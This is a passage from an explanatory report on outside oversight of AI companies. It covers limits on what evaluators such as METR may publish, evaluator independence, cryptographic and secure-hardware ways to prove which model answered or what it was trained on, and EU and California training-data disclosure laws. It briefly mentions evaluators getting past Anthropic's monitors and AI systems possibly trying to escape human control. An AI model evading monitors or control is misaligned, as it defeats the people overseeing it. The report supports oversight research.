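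*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives more of the Reuters account. The two people said both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that reviewers it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract stating that the laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, some companies have accepted much looser terms than Anthropic used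 in November.

The November assessment was consistent with a narrow reading of Amodei's promise, because METR published its key findings, including one that Anthropic may not have liked. But Anthropic controlled the evidence. Six weeks earlier, writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why findings alone are not enough.

Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor who certifies such a claim is therefore offering an opinion. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead, and to publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence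 meant.

She expects this to let companies learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry could also help set standards, and their incentives are different because a catastrophe would harm them and they gain much less from going faster. She also expects publication to expose the evaluators to scrutiny, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

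For the first benefit, Cotra hopes that competitors will learn from published evidence, but Anthropic redacted evidence to prevent that. The conflict is mild for evidence about safeguards, because a company that learned how a METR researcher got past Anthropic's monitors could improve its own, which would make everyone safer. But numbers on the speed of research may be both evidence of danger and a trade secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions.

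Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible. For the Hugging Face report, she and her colleagues published an appendix on their methods but not their prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can, but nobody could say the same of readers of the November assessment.

As a fallback, METR lets a company redact what it likes, but METR may say whether the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These statements are informative because they differ between reports. METR reported that nothing important was missing from the four-company and Hugging Face reports, beyond what it noted, and that a great deal was missing from the Anthropic one. The statements also rule out the innocent explanation for a gap in Dye's model of disclosure, that the company has no evidence to disclose, because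 readers learn that the evidence exists and that someone outside the company has seen it. Readers still can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

### Who picks and pays the reviewers

Readers who can't check the evidence have to rely on the reviewer, and for now the companies choose the reviewers. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should have expertise and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. It named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions.

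The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI arm. According to an earlier Next Web headline, which Stan links to, Anthropic is paying the firm and admitted in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors are subject to legal rules on independence and to professional bodies that can punish them. AI evaluators have no comparable rules yet.

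METR refuses payment, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) still concludes that it is not a meaningful check. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR also accepts free tokens, which are worth money. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided them, and that it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

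Gyges also examines METR's funding, which recently included $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main backers are investors in Anthropic, though Gyges concedes that METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient. The complaint about METR's size is easier to assess. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR can study a few questions well but cannot monitor the whole company.

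Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. If these critics are right, a reviewer might exaggerate the danger, whereas Gyges's criticism implies that a reviewer might go easy on Anthropic.

METR's record helps somewhat in weighing these charges. Its review of the February report suggests that it will stand up to Anthropic. METR called the company's evidence inadequate and caught an error in how it had counted its own survey. It later found that Anthropic's July models might have crossed a threshold the company had set for itself. A captured reviewer would probably have kept quiet. The November estimate is a poor test of METR's independence, because Amodei had been warning about the same acceleration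 since September. METR's criticisms show that it will publish problems it finds, but they don't show that it gets to see everything it should.

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently repeat METR's analysis. A second team could test METR's judgment by examining the same redacted evidence, and nobody would have to publish it. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

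Some researchers want to set the terms of access for outside reviewers before companies settle them one contract at a time. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, reported that more than 100 experts signed a public letter in September calling for more independent oversight. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) described the letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as a list of conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

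Gyges points out that even with better terms, Anthropic could still dismiss METR, which no bank can do to its regulator. Some people have therefore turned to legislatures. Mowshowitz wants the United States Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment and whatever else it knows, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested. On November 27 a UK parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted report, but unlike a subpoena, a request leaves the decision with the company. In either case the legislators would need expert help to interpret what they received, since METR and Anthropic each had trouble agreeing internally about what much of it meant.

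## Technical proofs about facts that stay secret

Readers of METR's November assessment had to take its word for what the redacted evidence showed. For some claims, a company can instead use cryptography to prove that a statement about its model or data is true without revealing either, so outsiders have less need to trust the company or a reviewer it has given access.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside evaluations need to protect both the company's privacy and the evaluator's, and that current arrangements neglect the evaluator's. An evaluator who sends questions to a company's servers risks having them used in training, which is partly why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI benchmark, not the fully private ones. Questions about hacking may also contain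 material too sensitive to share with anyone. The paper adds that a company may be tempted to show evaluators one version of a model and sell another.

### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A company that publishes the hash of its model has therefore committed itself to that exact model, although the hash reveals practically nothing about it. If the secret is something short, such as the number of problems a model failed to solve, outsiders could hash every plausible number until one matched. The company prevents this by adding random characters to the secret before hashing it.

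For a large dataset, the company can hash each piece, or shard, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and publish that final hash. To prove later that a particular shard was among 1,024, it needs to reveal only that shard and ten hashes.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

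Proofs about a long computation also rely on random checks. In many systems, the company encodes a record of the computation as polynomials, so that an error anywhere would change them. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at d points at most. If d is a million and the checker picks one of 2⁶⁴ points at random, a false polynomial has less than a one in ten trillion chance of passing. Checking the proof can therefore be far quicker than repeating the computation.

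*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes such proofs for language-model training. It requires that an honest company can produce a proof the auditor accepts, that a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so, and that the auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

Secure hardware replaces most of this mathematics with trust in a chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". It is meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. The chip uses a key that nobody can extract to sign a hash of the software it is running. Outsiders compare that hash with the hash of the published software.

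This protection fails if someone bypasses it or if the software inside is flawed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a recent breach of each kind at companies that host AI models.

### Proving which model answered

Customers of a hosted model can't tell from a reply whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show which model produced a reply.

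The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that this takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. After the model replies, the provider's hardware produces a proof that the committed weights generated the reply. The customer checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. A single H100, a common AI chip, proved about 110 tokens per second. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers had proved this model's output only once before FlashProve, and that 1,000 tokens took them 14.3 hours. FlashProve can prove that many in about nine seconds, but it reaches that speed only when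 it proves 24 requests together. A single request of 1,024 tokens, the current maximum, takes about a minute to prove and another 17 seconds to check on ordinary processors.

The proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as the reply. A service that runs on 1,000 chips would need at least 70,000 more to prove every reply. Proving a random one in a thousand would add less than a tenth to its normal computing, but customers would have to choose which replies to check after receiving them, because otherwise the provider could use the right model for those replies alone.

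Anthropic's team used the proof checker Lean to verify the protocol's main guarantees. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The program that generates the proofs hasn't been formally verified. A bug there might leak information about the weights, though it shouldn't let a false proof through, because the checking program is meant to withstand dishonest provers.

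Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the computation and then reveals only randomly chosen parts of it. On models up to Llama-2-7B, this cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which another provider can verify with a fraction of the original computation. This suits open models better than closed ones because the second provider needs the weights.

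### Comparing samples instead

Outsiders can also check for a swapped model without the provider's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies from a commercial service and from a copy of the weights the provider claims to use, then test whether both sets could have come from the same model.

Their best test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Let S be the average count for a pair of replies. The test calculates

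D = S(service, service) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(service, reference)

Suppose two replies from the service match at 12 positions on average, as do two from the reference copy, but a reply from the service and one from the reference copy match at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the models were identical, D would be close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both sets of replies drawn from the reference copy.

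Gao and colleagues tried this in simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models compressed to save money or altered to watermark their text. It detected every substitution of an entirely different model, except between some members of the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations, chance alone would produce only one or two such results. Some services' replies differed from those of Meta's weights more than a different model's replies would have.

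A positive result doesn't show what the provider changed or whether the change was deliberate. A provider that recognizes the test prompts could also avoid detection by using the right model only for those prompts. The test requires reference weights, which nobody outside the company has for a closed model, but customers can still compare a closed model's replies with its earlier ones to see whether it has changed. FlashProve can prove the origin of a particular reply, which no comparison of samples can do, but it works only if the provider cooperates.

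### Proving a test score

A test score comes from applying a marking rule to a model's replies, so a company can in principle prove it in the same way. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for closed models. The company commits to its weights, runs the test, and publishes the score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone can check the score without access to the weights, although the proof reveals some of the model's architecture.

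The proof alone shows only that some model with that score exists. Showing that customers are getting the same model also requires proofs, tied to the same commitment, that it produced the replies they receive.

Schnabl and colleagues described South's method as orders of magnitude slower than their own, but proofs have since become much faster. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 500 replies of 1,024 tokens each in about 78 minutes, which would be affordable for a short multiple-choice test. That much computing would not be enough for most of the tests that now matter, because a model working on a hard programming task produces far more than 1,024 tokens.

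A score can also be misleading even when its proof is valid. The model may have trained on the test questions, or the company may have tested 27 variants and proved only the best result.

### Running the audit inside secure hardware

Schnabl and colleagues designed their audit for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The auditor first agrees with a regulator on the test questions and marking software. A secure machine then starts up and proves which software it is running. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The machine runs the test, releases a single overall result, and signs a record that links this result to the hashes of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log. Customers can later use the model inside another secure machine, which won't run if the hash of the weights doesn't match the one in the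 log.

The largest model Schnabl and colleagues tried was Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to fit the available memory. The secure machine had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the secure machine, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Judging by its table, the paper's headline figure of 21.7 times appears to compare the GPU with a standard processor without the secure hardware. They expect that a version with secure GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

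Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU, from 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU to 51.4%. The system can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two are equally safe.

Everyone involved must trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Repeating the audit on several makers' hardware would make the result harder to fake but also make leaks more likely, because a flaw in any one machine could expose the weights and the questions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, adds that such hardware offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and typically can't handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

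Releasing only one number protects the developer but limits what the auditor can learn. The three investigators at OpenAI needed transcripts to work out what its agents had done, and they would have learned very little from an overall score.

### Proving what a model was trained on

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to check whether a model's weights came from the data its developer declared. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

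Before training starts, the developer has to hash every item of data and combine the hashes into a seed. This seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it trains on the data. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order. This makes it very hard to work backwards from the finished weights to an innocent-looking dataset that could have produced them.

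The verifier then looks for traces of each document d in the weights W at each checkpoint, using

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. Membership inference relies on a similar but much fainter trace in the finished model. If the jumps are missing or the weights have moved suspiciously far between two checkpoints, the verifier can repeat that part of the training and compare the results, allowing some margin for the small random differences that hardware introduces.

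Choi and colleagues estimate that, with 1% of the data sampled, the first two checks take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting retraining. They ran most of their experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and also looked for the traces in Pythia models with up to a billion. These models are tiny by current standards, though the traces grew stronger in larger ones.

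The checks exposed several kinds of forgery, including checkpoints from two training runs joined together. Undeclared data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't calculate M for a document it doesn't have. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. But a modest amount of extra data in a few places would escape detection. Choi and colleagues acknowledge their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

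It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, an important part of how companies now train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and the developer can't hash those attempts before the model makes them.

The verifier in this scheme sees all the data and weights, much like a reviewer with confidential access. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for this access. The developer publishes commitments to the data and the weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that training on the data produced the weights. The developer can then prove its answers to questions such as whether the data contains a particular copyrighted work. Only the model's architecture has to be public.

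Cost is the main obstacle for large models. FlashProve's lower figure for proving a reply is 70 times the computing needed to produce it. If the same ratio held for training, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $7 billion. In May 2026, the AViD summary still listed evidence about training as a direction for future research.

### Spot checks and missing data

An auditor can check a committed dataset with less work by sampling it. Suppose a company has committed to its data in shards and declared where each came from. The auditor picks 300 shards at random, the company opens them, and the auditor compares them with the declarations. If 1% of all the shards are falsely declared, the probability that the sample contains none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, if a share f of the shards is falsely declared, a random sample of n shards contains none of them with probability (1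 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of shards that are false | Chance that 300 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |

Checking 300 shards is about as informative for a dataset of a billion shards as for one of 100,000. The auditor must choose the shards after the company has made its commitment, or the company could remove problematic data from only those shards. Sampling is nearly useless for finding a single book, because a novel of 100,000 words makes up one part in 100 million of a dataset of ten trillion words. Finding it requires searching every shard, which software inside secure hardware could do without showing anyone the rest of the data.

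None of these checks can detect a second dataset that the company trained on but never committed to. Every shard the auditor opens will be genuine, no matter how many they open. The commitment proves that the company hasn't changed the committed data since publishing the hash, but it doesn't prove that the company trained on nothing else.

A full proof of training would go further, because undeclared data would have changed the weights and the proof would fail. But it would cover only the data that went directly into that model. A company could train one model on pirated books, have it write textbooks, and train a second model on those. It could then truthfully declare only the textbooks for the second model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a model was not trained on a given dataset as a question that still needs research.

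A company can also leave out test results. It could reduce this problem by committing to each model and test in a public log before running the test, so that a missing result would be obvious. But the log wouldn't show tests that the company ran privately.

To find those, or an undeclared training run, outsiders would have to account for all of the company's chips. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed sensors that measure a data centre's power use, which could give a rough idea of what its chips are doing without revealing trade secrets. If the declared work accounted for only 70 out of 100 days of activity, the company would have to explain the other 30. The sensors couldn't identify the data the company had used in those 30 days, and they would miss any work on chips it had rented elsewhere.

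## Training data disclosed under law and court order

The technical checks on training data all need the company's cooperation, but legislators and judges can compel disclosure. The European Union has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. Authors and newspapers have sought the same information through copyright lawsuits, and a few have revealed facts that no company had volunteered.

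### What the two statutes require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including developers of open models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The summary must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and cover every stage of training, from pretraining to the final adjustments.

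California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must address twelve topics, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and filtered it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*).

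| | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The Commission's template | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type, such as text or video | General ranges |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | A description of sources, with no list of domains |
| Copyright | Whether the developer licensed any data, and how it respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
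| Enforcer | The EU's AI Office | No designated agency; the state attorney general or private plaintiffs can sue under a general law on unfair competition |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation |

The EU's ranges for dataset size are very broad. For text, they are under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and over ten trillion, so the largest dataset in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. A developer that only selected a range would not earn the Foundation Model Transparency Index's point for dataset size, which requires a figure.

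The EU template requires more detail about public datasets, meaning collections that anyone can download for free. A developer must name and link to each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. An important dataset can still go unnamed. If a developer used a trillion tokens of public text datasets, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 books at 100,000 words each is about 27 billion tokens, so the developer could describe it only in general terms.

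The template requires a developer that scraped websites itself to name its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), give the dates of collection and list the top domains. Smaller companies may list only the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. A list that meets these requirements would probably include a newspaper's website but might omit a novelist's small one. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

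Neither law has a general exemption for trade secrets. The Commission's template protects them by limiting what developers must disclose. A developer need only say whether it licensed data from rights holders and of what type. It need not give the exact mixture of its training data, or name other private datasets unless they are already publicly known. California's legislators protected secrets by requiring less detail. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after industry objections, they changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and accepted ranges in place of exact counts.

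The EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that it rolled back nothing already in force. The duty to publish a summary of training data therefore remains in place. It has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Models released before the duty began generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms.

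### A full summary and a thin one

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for every EU summary published by January 2026. They found four, plus a Microsoft file that resembled one. Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, had the best summary, and Microsoft's file for its Phi-4 model was the worst. The scores below are for transparency, which in this study covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct.

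| Part of the template | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Scraped websites | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Data processing | 100% | 52% |
| Overall, including general information and presentation | 93% | 33% |

The Swiss team filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply, so readers can tell whether the team used no data of a given type or chose not to disclose it. The team also got full marks on public datasets, for which the template requires names and links. A publisher could use the links to download the data and search it for its own articles.

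The same publisher could conclude almost nothing from the Phi-4 file. Whole sections are missing, including the one on user data, so a reader can't tell whether Microsoft trained the model on its customers' text. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft didn't say, and wrote instead that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The file is uninformative, but it does not show that Microsoft broke the law. Microsoft never labelled it as the summary the law requires, and because it released Phi-4 in December 2024, it has until August 2027 to publish one.

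A high score doesn't always mean readers learn much. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored 87% for a summary of a model trained only on licensed data. The template requires very little about licensed data, so Bria could complete it without naming any suppliers.

### How the companies scored

Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 items and scored each one 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient. They weighted the items by importance, averaged the results by section, and converted the totals into letter grades for transparency and for usefulness. Usefulness covers whether readers can find the document, understand it and act on it.

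One person scored each summary and another then checked the scores, which is weaker than having two people score independently. The totals are also hard to reproduce. The paper describes them as averages of the section scores, but a plain average would give Hugging Face's summary 70% for usefulness and the summary for Bielik, a Polish model, 83%. The published figures are 86% for Hugging Face and 71% for Bielik, which reverses their order. The gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is far too wide for this to matter, but a difference between a B and a C is weak evidence that one summary is better than another.

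None of the January summaries came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that large developers were playing "a game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish the first fully compliant summary. Waiting carried no risk of a fine before August.

Many more summaries appeared as that date approached. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the study's authors work, had found 39 by August 7, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, 64 of them with grades.

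| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

The August review explains the low grades. The template requires developers to list the main websites they scraped, but the lab found no developer that had done so. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. Each version is a snapshot from a different period, so a publisher can't tell which of its pages were in the data. The lab also found that the summaries mentioned none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary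 doesn't name any scraped domain.

The lab found no summary for 46 more models that it believes need one. They include four of IBM's Granite models and two from Writer, although IBM and Writer were the top two companies in the 2025 Transparency Index. A company can evidently be very open with researchers who contact it and still neglect a legal form. But the summaries may exist somewhere the lab didn't look, since it complains that even published ones are very difficult to find.

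Blankvoort and colleagues argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded laboratories can too. This answers any complaint about the work involved, but it doesn't address the legal risk, which is much smaller for developers that used only open or licensed data.

### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, argue that laws on training data tend to fail in three ways. Companies may have to disclose the wrong things (the specification gap), nobody may make them do it properly (the enforcement gap), and the disclosures may change nothing (the impact gap). Shen and colleagues wrote when few companies had published EU summaries, so the documents published since then can be used to test their argument.

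The specification gap is the difference between what legislators want to achieve and what they require. Shen and colleagues work out the least disclosure that would serve each of the usual goals.

| Goal | Minimum disclosure needed | Do these two laws require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a model's training data contains any personal information | A description of the data | Yes, in general terms |
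| Find out whether a particular book or person is in the data | Yes-or-no answers about individual documents | No |
| Judge whether the data represents a population fairly | A large random sample, or all the data | No |

The California statements fit this criticism. OpenAI listed publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged in it that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Nearly everything people write is copyrighted as soon as they write it, so every large developer could say the same, and authors learn nothing from it. Anthropic's statement was the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues found that it too was not specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal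 data.

The Apertus summary is a partial exception because readers who can download the datasets it names can search them for a particular book, even though the law requires only a description. Outsiders can therefore check much more of the training data when a developer relies on public collections than when it does its own scraping.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with food labels, which campaigners for AI disclosure often invoke as a model. The US Food and Drug Administration found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, leaving shoppers to trust numbers that nobody was checking, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Labels can still be useful under weak enforcement, as the salad dressing study showed.

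They expected enforcement to be better in Europe than in California, where no agency is responsible for it and the lack of a standard format makes monitoring hard. A private plaintiff in California, such as an author, would also have to show a financial loss from the missing disclosure itself, not from the use of the book.

The European record supports the case for penalties. All six of the large developers that had published nothing in January had published at least one summary by the time of the tracker. But so far the threat of a fine has been more reliable at getting developers to publish documents than at getting them to include detail. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*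 reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and had contacted those with no published summary. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine.

The accuracy of a training data summary is harder to enforce. The Commission has said that the AI Office will not check whether a developer used particular works. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the office's confidential channel for whistleblowers. This channel may be more useful than any test on the finished model, because an employee who built the dataset knows what the summary leaves out.

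The impact gap remains even if companies disclose the right things accurately. Shen and colleagues give three reasons: most people won't read or understand the documents, they may have no better product to switch to, and companies may change their wording but not their conduct. For example, after the United States made sesame labelling compulsory, more foods listed sesame because companies were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for under-reporting it. Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted material carries a similarly low risk of penalty.

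It is too early to know whether the summaries have changed what developers collect. Customers can now choose models with better summaries, but these are mostly small models that can't replace Claude or ChatGPT for demanding work. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists and researchers. This seems to be partly working in Europe, where the Dublin lab graded the summaries, Euractiv reported the results, and the Commission has since pursued companies that published nothing.

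Orr objects that even a complete list of contents wouldn't explain why a company chose them. For instance, developers don't say how their crawlers select pages, and research on crawlers suggests that the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. That explanation matters a great deal to someone studying bias, but an author who wants to know whether a company copied her book needs the list of contents first.

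### xAI's challenge in California

Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI also relies on the Fourteenth. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" and the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It also argued that consumers would gain nothing from the information, so only competitors would really benefit.

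On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator* (Jones Walker, 2026) points out that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in May it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The appeal was still pending when Orr wrote in late October.

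Supporters of the law have also filed briefs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes one arguing that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The institute thinks governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets.

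That objection is only partly right. A company's selection from public material can be a valuable secret even if every item in it is public. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and other companies' summaries have revealed little. OpenAI's lists four broad kinds of data, and a competitor could hardly copy its methods from that. The same vagueness supports xAI's other argument, because such a summary is of little use to consumers either. California could argue that companies should publish more detailed statements, but that would strengthen the trade-secret claim.

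xAI has meanwhile published summaries for at least two models in Europe, where the template is more demanding and the fines are far larger. This doesn't settle the constitutional question, since European law has no First Amendment. It does suggest that xAI can describe its data in general terms and stay in business.

### What copyright lawsuits brought out

During discovery, the pretrial stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath. Discovery has produced the most specific public evidence about where AI companies got the books they trained on.

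In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their work. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling describes how the company built its library. In 2021 Anthropic downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, and then at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen). In 2022 it downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library. Later it bought millions of printed books and had them cut from their bindings and scanned. Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not.

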